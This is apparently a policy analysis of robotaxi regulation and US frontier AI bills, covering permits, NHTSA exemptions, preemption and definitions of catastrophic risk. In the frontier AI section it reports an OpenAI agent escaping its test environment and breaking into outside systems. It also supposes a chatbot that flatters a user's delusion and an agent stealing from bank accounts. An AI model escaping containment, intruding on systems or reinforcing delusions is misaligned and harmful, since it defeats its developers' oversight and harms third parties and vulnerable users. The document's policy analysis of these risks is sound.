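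The school bus fault partly supports the Texas approach, because a stricter test at the start would probably have missed it. The fault arrived with a software release months after Waymo had started carrying passengers in Austin. Waymo owns the cars and can update all of them in under two weeks, so correcting faults as they appear is more practical than it would be for cars with thousands of separate owners. The weakness is that someone has to notice the fault and check that the correction worked. In Austin, a school district with cameras on its buses did much of this monitoring.

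Supporters also point to safety. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas told a hearing in February 2026 that data increasingly show automated vehicles reducing crashes, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The same report found that Austin's public dashboard listed only one collision involving an automated vehicle between January and early June. Waymo's driverless system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, so it has a long record to judge.

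If robotaxis prevent many serious crashes, a slower permit process could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This argument is much stronger for Waymo than for a newcomer, but a company that has never carried a passenger signs the same statement and gets the same authorization as Waymo. Texas does not ask either company for the crash data that would distinguish them.

The legislature could change that without giving up automatic approval. It could let TxDMV require companies that are already operating to regularly report crashes, school bus violations and obstructed emergency crews. The department would then have evidence for deciding whether a fleet is dangerous.

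## Federal vehicle safety law, exemptions and limits on the states

Texas accepts a company's written statement that its cars meet federal safety standards, and the federal government mostly does the same. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA does not issue a general permit for cars. None of the standards covers how well a computer drives, so a company can add self-driving software to a car with ordinary controls and put it on the road without any federal decision about the software.

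### Recalls instead of permits

American companies can deploy a new vehicle technology unless NHTSA finds it unsafe, whereas some other countries make companies wait for a regulator's approval. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, has called the American approach "elegant and effective", according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. The agency's main safeguard is the recall. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to fix it, even if the vehicle meets every specific standard. Manufacturers usually recall their vehicles before NHTSA orders them to, as Waymo did over the school buses in Austin.

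Recalls can work quickly for company-owned fleets like Waymo's, but NHTSA has to learn about a fault first, and its crash reports leave out most incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Most robotaxis also need no federal approval beforehand, so the agency has no earlier chance to ask about ambulances. The exception is a vehicle that does not meet federal safety standards, because its maker needs an exemption.

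### Zoox and the exemption criteria

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with two rows of inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Under 49 U.S.C. 30113, NHTSA may temporarily exempt such a vehicle if it finds that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the aims of the vehicle safety law. It must also find that one of four grounds applies:

- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply
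- the exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires
- the exemption would make it easier to develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety
- compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

Except in cases of hardship, an exemption can cover no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

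Zoox applied on the last ground in August 2025, asking NHTSA to waive parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wipers (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2026). NHTSA then asked for more information on the vehicle's design, driving system and operations. The public file also contains an emergency response guide and first responder training material (NHTSA, 2026), so the agency had some evidence of how Zoox planned to deal with fire crews.

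NHTSA granted the exemption for two years from July 31, 2026. The agency, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), noted that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and concluded that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. Axios explained that the decision must focus on the vehicle, for example on whether it stops within as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. Under that test, a tendency to block fire engines would not count against Zoox.

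This reasoning is partly fair. Waymo's current cars can go into service without an exemption, so they face no federal driving test, and it would be odd to make Zoox pass one only because its vehicle has no pedals. But the statute also requires a finding about the public interest. In the job discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that "public interest" takes its meaning from a statute's purposes, and one purpose of the vehicle safety law is to prevent traffic accidents. How well a robotaxi drives affects that, so NHTSA may have more room to consider it than the passage suggests.

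NHTSA has much more freedom over conditions, because the statute lets it grant an exemption on terms it considers appropriate. TTD, a federation of transportation unions, had asked it to require reports on any significant departure from expected performance, including "clustering and connectivity incidents" (TTD (2026)). NHTSA imposed similar conditions on Zoox, which must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures, and Morrison said it could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

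NHTSA thus treated the stops as outside its authority when it decided whether to approve the vehicle, but within its authority when it set the terms, which require Zoox to report such stops. This duty came a little over four years after the first stops in San Francisco's count, and it applies only to Zoox. Waymo, which has far more cars on the road, does not have to report these stops under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The exemption does not replace state permits. Carrier Management notes that Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares.

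### The Cybercab without an exemption

Tesla has deployed the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without asking for an exemption. The company began commercial service with a few of the vehicles in Austin on September 3, 2026. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit covering about 1,000 Cybercabs, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) reported.

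Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla argues the Cybercab already complies with the standards. Tesla has a strong commercial reason to say so, because an exemption would cap production and Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs. The roughly 1,000 vehicles under audit already equal about 40% of what an exemption would allow in a year.

The audit will examine how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab, according to the NHTSA document quoted by WardsAuto. Tesla has a better case for omitting a steering wheel than for omitting a brake pedal. Morrison has said that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although they refer to one indirectly (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). But NHTSA is proposing to remove the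 brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, which suggests that the agency thinks it applies to them now. When it announced the audit, NHTSA stressed that existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them.

Zoox also once tried to certify its own vehicle. In a letter defending that decision, it argued that NHTSA could resolve any ambiguity about manual controls by issuing an interpretation, though it understood the agency to require an exemption. If NHTSA still holds that view, it will have difficulty accepting Tesla's certification without treating Zoox unfairly. However, NHTSA could let Tesla apply late for an exemption, because a rule it announced in July in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* allows exemptions to cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect.

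The audit concerns equipment, so its result does not depend on how well Tesla's software drives. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, told Axios that the Zoox decision had taken the performance of Tesla's driving system out of self-certification. NHTSA can still investigate how the Cybercab drives, but only under its authority over defects.

### Which failures count as a safety defect

Under the vehicle safety law, a defect can be a fault in a car's performance. To justify a recall, the defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, which the law defines mainly in terms of an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

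A car that hits a pedestrian because its software misjudged the distance clearly has a safety defect. So does a car that illegally passes a school bus, even if it hits nobody, because doing so again could kill a child. Waymo has recalled cars over how they drove around school buses and construction zones, and neither recall required an injury first.

A blocked fire engine is harder to classify. A robotaxi that drives into an active fire scene creates an ordinary accident risk, and Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during emergencies. But if a robotaxi is only stopped in front of a fire station, NHTSA's best argument would be that an emergency driver has to swerve around it, perhaps into oncoming traffic, and risk a collision. That argument works on a busy street but not in an alley where the fire engine can only wait.

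NHTSA has not said whether a vehicle's inability to deal with emergency scenes is a safety defect. In its July letter to developers, the agency called this inability a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The letter mentions enforcement but, as Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, names no company and sets no performance standard. NHTSA could still seek a recall, because a performance fault can be a legal defect even if nothing is broken.

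A recall may not be enough to prevent a citywide stoppage like the one in San Francisco's blackout. NHTSA has long accepted that stalling in traffic can be a safety defect, because another car may hit the stalled one. A robotaxi that freezes at a dark traffic light creates a similar risk, though a smaller one if everyone is driving slowly. But a recall can only require a manufacturer to repair, replace or buy back its vehicles. It probably cannot make a company add staff to its emergency hotline or run fewer cars. Even if each of 800 cars has a tolerable chance of stalling, together they can block a city if they all stall for the same reason. A recall could address that shared cause if it lies in the software, but a limit on fleet size has to come from outside the recall process.

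### New rules for pedals and for driving

NHTSA is removing old standards and planning new ones. On June 25, 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Cars designed never to have a human driver would still have to brake as well as other cars. The agency is also revising standards on mirrors, wipers and lighting.

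These changes are sensible, since a car with no driver doesn't need mirrors. But NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once the changes are complete, and it would then lose the chance to attach conditions to them. Zoox has to report inappropriate stops as a condition of its exemption, which it needed because its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. If the standards stop requiring that equipment, Zoox's next vehicle could enter service without that duty, unless NHTSA imposes it on every company.

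The planned rules on driving could eventually fill this gap. In a July interview with Bloomberg, which Claims Journal republished, Morrison said that NHTSA wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an engineering standards group, to gather the data.

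Federal standards have to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell in advance whether its car will pass. NHTSA could probably write an objective test for sirens. An ambulance could approach from behind on a test track, and the car would have to clear the lane within a set number of seconds. A test for a blackout is much harder to design, because the trouble comes from many cars, overloaded remote staff and ordinary traffic all at once. NHTSA's new guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance may cover more of this, but companies do not have to follow it.

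### The emergency response bill

On July 28, 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would turn much of NHTSA's letter into law. According to Fischer, companies would have to give every fire department and emergency agency in their area a standard response guide and update it within five days of any important change. Within 90 days of enactment, they would need a 24-hour hotline that answers calls within 30 seconds. Officials could also close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply.

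The most important provision would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how automated vehicles support emergency crews. That would largely end the debate about whether a delayed ambulance counts as a traffic accident, because Congress would have explicitly told the agency to regulate that harm. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said many of these measures were already in place in the city (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). The 30-second and two-minute limits match California's rules. The bill would make a much bigger difference in Texas, which asks for an emergency plan but does not test how well it works. Waymo supports the bill, saying minimum guidelines would give the industry a consistent framework. The company already does much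 of what the bill requires, so complying would cost it little.

Mullin had earlier proposed a bill that would make companies publish data on incidents in which their cars stop unexpectedly or block emergency responders, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). San Francisco has been unable to get this data from Waymo through the CPUC.

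### What federal law leaves to the states

States can set their own permit criteria for robotaxis largely because NHTSA has not regulated how the cars drive. Under 49 U.S.C. 30103(b), once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state or city may have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. (Governments may set higher standards for vehicles they buy for their own use.) California could not, for example, require shorter stopping distances than the federal brake standard does. But no federal standard covers how a vehicle recognizes construction zones, so this provision does not preempt a state rule on that.

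For most of the twentieth century, this division was easy to apply. The federal government regulated the car, and the states licensed the driver, registered the vehicle, wrote the traffic laws and set insurance requirements. A manufacturer that sells nationally needs one brake design, whereas speed limits and turning rules depend on local roads. In a robotaxi, however, the software that drives is part of the car. A state that tests whether this software responds to a siren is testing a driver, as it does when a teenager applies for a license, but it is also setting a requirement for a manufacturer's product.

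NHTSA's planned competency rules could therefore limit the states even if Congress does nothing. If the agency adopts a standard for responding to emergency vehicles, a company could argue that it covers the same aspect of performance as California's permit rules, and that California must match the federal standard or drop its own. The state would answer that it is licensing a driver. NHTSA says the SAE project will inform a single national standard and eliminate the "patchwork" of existing rules. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program with power to override state laws, according to Fischer.

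### The SELF DRIVE Act

The main bill to limit the states is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on February 5, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require every manufacturer of an automated driving system to develop a safety case, similar to the one California now requires. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated three days later, kept this requirement but changed the details.

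The safety case would have to explain how the car detects and responds to emergency vehicles, emergency personnel and school buses. The manufacturer would give it to NHTSA on request but would not need the agency's approval. The substitute lists some contents as optional, including how the company monitors its cars in service and investigates near misses, which are the parts most likely to reveal a pattern of blocked ambulances. As in Texas, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which could include stopping in front of an ambulance.

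Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state or city could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of its system or vehicles. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that those manufacturers would have to report to a new federal database. The database would cover crashes that led to, for example, a death, a trip to hospital or a tow, but not a stalled car that nobody hits. People could still sue manufacturers under common law.

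Both versions preserve state and local laws on traffic, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. The substitute also preserves authority over a vehicle's operation that is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of its driving system. This addition is of limited help to states, because most of their concerns about robotaxis relate to how the system performs.

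A House Energy and Commerce panel voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to advance the bill. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected an eventual bipartisan agreement (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee. The full committee has passed a broader vehicle bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, but without major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight (2026)). A separate transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains a framework for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, but the framework would probably not cover ordinary robotaxis. These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its new term begins in January 2027.

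### Which state permit criteria would survive

The SELF DRIVE Act's effect on state permits depends on what it means to introduce a vehicle into interstate commerce. On a narrow reading, the Act protects only making and selling cars, so a state could still refuse a permit to run a taxi service with them. On a broad reading, a company like Waymo also introduces its cars by deploying them, and a permit requirement partly prohibits that deployment. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the clause broadly, as preventing states from restricting these vehicles. The text gives the broad reading some support, because Congress would hardly need to preserve traffic and congestion laws if the clause covered only making and selling cars.

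The table applies the broad reading to the substitute text.

| State permit criterion or rule | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's review of a safety case before service | Preempted | It can keep a car off the road because of how its system performs |
| Limits on roads, speed or weather for safety reasons | Probably preempted | They restrict deployment because of performance |
| Limits on fleet size | Survive if they relate to congestion | The bill preserves congestion management |
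| The CPUC's Passenger Safety Plan | Mostly survives | Most of it concerns service to riders |
| Emergency hotlines and response plans | Probably survive | They concern the company's operations |
| Texas's statement that a car can stop safely | Doubtful | It concerns performance, but is easy to meet |
| Registration and insurance | Survive | The bill preserves both |
| Traffic tickets and fines for blocking crews | Survive | The bill preserves traffic laws |
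| State reports on crashes in the federal database | Preempted | The bill bars them expressly |
| State reports on stalled cars without a crash | Probably survive | The reporting ban covers only crashes |

Under the narrow reading, the ban on crash reports would remain, but most of the other criteria would survive. A court would have to choose between the two readings, and states might wait years for a ruling.

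The bill would also give states a reason to be careful about how they justify limits on robotaxis. California could cap Waymo's fleet to reduce congestion, but a cap based on the cars' poor response to emergencies would be open to challenge. Similarly, the state's nuclear moratorium survived because the Supreme Court accepted that its purpose was economic. The bill would preserve cities' existing powers without adding new ones, so it would not help cities in Texas, where state law already forbids them to regulate robotaxis.

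### The dispute over a national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a car should not need a different approval in every state. More than 35 states have rules on automated vehicles, and legislators in 25 states proposed 67 new bills in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. NHTSA says this patchwork has stifled innovation for years. Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that Latta presents his bill as a way to answer open questions about public and passenger safety. The argument for preemption is strongest for small companies and for trucks that cross several states in a day, and weaker for Waymo, which has built large fleets in both California and Texas under very different rules.

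State governments object that the bill would weaken their oversight before anything replaces it. AlgeriaTech reports that the National Governors Association warned of a "safety vacuum". Smart Cities Dive describes concern that the data requirements may be insufficient. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress in January that some of the vehicle proposals under consideration would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users (Brooks (2026)).

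The SELF DRIVE Act's timing is a reason to side with the states. A company could claim protection from state law as soon as it had developed a safety case, but NHTSA would have until September 2027 to issue its rule on safety cases and could take four years to recommend further standards. When Congress limited towns' power over cell towers, it required the towers to meet emission limits set by the FCC. The Act would instead let a company displace a state's judgment with its own account of its safety. The Act's supporters can reply that traffic law, lawsuits and federal recalls would remain.

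California's freeway ban is a good test of that reply. The DMV imposed it after Waymo's recall over construction zones had not reliably fixed the problem. Under the broad reading of the bill, Waymo could challenge such a ban as a partial prohibition based on how its system performs. The state could still ticket each car that entered a closure, but it would have to wait for NHTSA or the company to keep the rest of the fleet off the freeway.

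## Frontier AI bills, state AI laws and the risks they cover

Robotaxi companies need state permission to operate in California and Texas, but no American statute requires a permit to release a frontier AI model, one of the most advanced general-purpose systems behind chatbots and software agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals and finds that all three would let the government block dangerous models. If Congress passes one of them, the bill's definition of danger will work much like a list of permit criteria, and a regulator may be unable to act on harms that the definition leaves out.

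### The state laws already enacted

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on January 1, 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which has three parts. The first is scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the damage must arise from "a single incident". Third, the model must cause it in one of these ways:

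- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

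SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and gives no official the power to stop a release. A company that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law, but the company decides what the framework promises. It could promise to test for harms outside the statutory definition, though few companies have much reason to make extra promises that the state can enforce.

California officials cannot add a harm to the definition by regulation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can make the changes.

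New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, including the threshold of 50 people. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, but that office will not be able to refuse a model either. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

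Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The three federal proposals

None of the three federal proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the proposals differ in how a model would reach the public.

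The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Trahan has since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) borrows most of California's definition, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement. It adds cyber weapons to the list and covers "assistance that is not publicly available" from a model, whereas California's definition covers expert-level assistance.

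Under this bill, licensed private organizations would also assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

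This comparison counts benefits of any size but only harms from catastrophic incidents. If a model saved millions of office workers an hour each week but made millions of other people lose an hour each week, only the time saved would count. A model could therefore pass even if its ordinary harms were larger than its ordinary benefits.

The new official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have little room to correct this. A summary of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the official's rulemaking authority "narrow". The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for company frameworks and license the assessors, but the bill's section on rulemaking does not mention adding a harm to the definition of catastrophic risk. The official could also raise the size thresholds that decide which models and companies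 the law covers, which could release a company from the law as computing gets cheaper. The official could not lower them to cover a smaller company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. A company would not have to meet a federal test before release, so the government would have to find a reason to intervene.

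The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3, 2026, reverses that default by barring a company from releasing an advanced model until it has approval. Because this is a full permit requirement, the exact wording of the approval criteria would matter even more than in the other bills. If the regulator must approve any model that passes a set of listed tests, the tests become a closed list, as in Texas's robotaxi law. The regulator could respond to a danger that nobody had foreseen in 2026 if the law also let it consider public safety in general.

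Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

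Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Since officials would write the safety standards, the SAFE AI Act probably leaves the most room to cover new harms without new legislation. Jacobs described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But a company could challenge a standard that went beyond the statute's purpose, and since *Loper Bright*, courts would not have to accept the agency's view of how far that purpose extends. The draft's emergency power is narrower than its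 standards, because Jacobs says it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could a regulator block a model? | Could it add new harms without legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, in force from January 2027 | No | No |
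| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Yes, by refusing approval | Depends on the approval criteria |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, including by emergency order | Probably, through its safety standards |

A law that lets the government block AI models can also limit that power so tightly that it is hard to use. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had pitched to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's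 controls. The list, as Politico described it, does not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft reflected sensible policies the company had advocated since June. A precise list protects developers from officials who want to block a model for political reasons. But the word "only" would also stop officials from acting on strong evidence of a danger outside the list, or of a listed danger that was serious but not yet imminent.

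### Four failures and the definitions

Suppose a model guides someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The state laws clearly cover this, because they define a risk that a company has to consider before anyone is hurt, and a virus could easily injure more than 50 people in one release. The July FRONTIER text covers it too, but a developer might dispute the word "assistance". A model can help an attacker by correcting mistakes in a published procedure. That may well be expert-level help, but a developer could say that the help was publicly available because the procedure was.

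An agent that attacks a real software project is a harder case. Something similar happened during an evaluation in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation.

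An autonomous cyberattack is on California's list, but the size requirement would exclude most attacks on a single project. The main exception is an attack on a project that much other software depends on, because malicious code could spread from it to hospitals or banks. An excluded attack might still count as a critical safety incident that the company has to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the July FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model. A developer would therefore probably have to report an intrusion like OpenAI's under the federal bill, but probably not in California, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits this case well, because the owners of the attacked project are third parties and the developer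 did not intend the attack.

A chatbot can also worsen a user's mental illness, for example by agreeing for weeks with a man's belief that his neighbors are poisoning him, until he stops taking his medication. If the same model seriously harmed a thousand people this way, each case would probably be a separate incident. Even if a court treated them as one incident, flattering a delusion involves no weapon, cyberattack, listed crime or escape from control. A chatbot could therefore contribute to far more than 50 deaths without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

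Other laws cover part of this harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. Families can also bring ordinary negligence claims. These laws regulate the product or compensate the victim, but none lets an official consider the harm when a company decides to release a new model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help much either, because a user who chooses to talk to a chatbot is not a third party in the usual sense.

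Many small losses can add up to a large one. If a coding model makes the same mistake at 2,000 companies and costs each of them $1 million, the total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold. These losses probably wouldn't qualify, because they happen at different places and times and carelessness is not one of the listed crimes. Theft is listed, so if an agent stole $20 from each of 60 million bank accounts, for a total of $1.2 billion, the case would depend on whether a court saw one incident or 60 million. Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER text defines an incident.

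| Failure | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Counts | Counts | Very likely counts | Very likely counts |
| Agent attacks a software project | Counts only if the possible damage is catastrophic | The same, but any loss of control is a reportable incident | Unclear | Developer probably liable |
| Chatbot worsens a user's illness | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear | Counts only if the safety standards cover it |
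| Many small losses | Count only if they form one incident of a listed kind | The same | Unclear | Developer may be liable to third parties |

The entries for the two state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply the definitions of catastrophic risk in those texts. The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are less certain because they are inferred from how each proposal would work.

The high threshold has a reasonable purpose, but it justifies limiting the power to block models much more than it justifies limiting reports. Blocking a model is drastic when millions of people and businesses may be waiting for it, and a regulator with a small staff should probably work on pandemics before billing errors. Reporting is a small burden for a large developer, and many reports of small failures could show that a bigger one is coming. The July FRONTIER text partly reflects this, because its list of reportable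 incidents includes losses of control and thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow a thief to run it), even if they hurt nobody. It still has no category for harm to a chatbot's users.

As with San Francisco's stalled robotaxis, the pattern of harm from chatbots becomes clear only when someone counts the cases. The state frontier laws don't require anyone to count the users whose problems a chatbot has made worse.

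### The executive order of December 2025

While states were passing these laws, the federal government was trying to block them. Its first major attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025.

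The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also gave assignments to the Federal Trade Commission and the FCC, and asked the President's advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The draft was to exempt state laws on some subjects, including child safety.

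According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that month, some of them about chatbots, but the parties disagreed over whether federal rules should override state ones.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down, but it needs a basis in the Constitution or a federal statute. The threat to broadband money may have influenced legislators in poorer states more than the threat of a lawsuit. The broadband threat did not stop California, where SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. Eleven months later, Ziosi (2026) examined in *Trust but Verify* how the state should implement the law, and argued that its choices would affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

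### The FCC and state AI laws

The FCC's assignment was the most direct threat to laws like SB 53. The order directed the agency to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC had to do this within 90 days after the Commerce Department identified the onerous state laws.

In September 2025, as part of its work on barriers to building communications networks, the FCC had already asked for comments on whether state or local AI rules effectively prevented companies from providing telecommunications services. A request for comments has no effect on state law, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted any rule since then that displaces a state AI law. Its best-known binding decision on AI is much narrower. In February 2024, it ruled that the federal restrictions on robocalls apply to calls with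 AI-generated voices. Congress had clearly given the FCC power over robocalls but has given it no similar power over AI models.

That difference matters because of *Mozilla v. FCC*, a 2019 D.C. Circuit case about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down particular websites. In 2018, the FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules and reclassified broadband as an "information service", a category over which it has little regulatory power. It also declared that states could not impose the repealed rules or stricter ones.

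The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. It reasoned that a federal agency's rule overrides state law only because Congress has given the agency power to make that rule. The FCC had given up the authority it had used to impose net neutrality when it put broadband in the less regulated category. The court held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

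The FCC had argued that it was protecting a federal policy of leaving broadband largely unregulated. The majority answered that an agency's preference for deregulation is not a law, and that only Congress could make it one. Judge Williams dissented on this point, arguing that the power to choose the lighter category should include the power to stop states from undoing that choice. He also worried that a provider serving several states may in effect have to follow the strictest state's rules. But his approach would let an agency prevent all regulation of a subject by deciding that the subject was outside its own powers.

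After the Mozilla ruling, Congress could still expressly preempt state net neutrality laws, as it had done for cell towers, and a company could still argue that a particular state rule conflicted with a valid federal one. The FCC had instead tried to preempt all state rules in advance, with no federal rule for them to conflict with. California had passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block it, largely for the reasons given in Mozilla.

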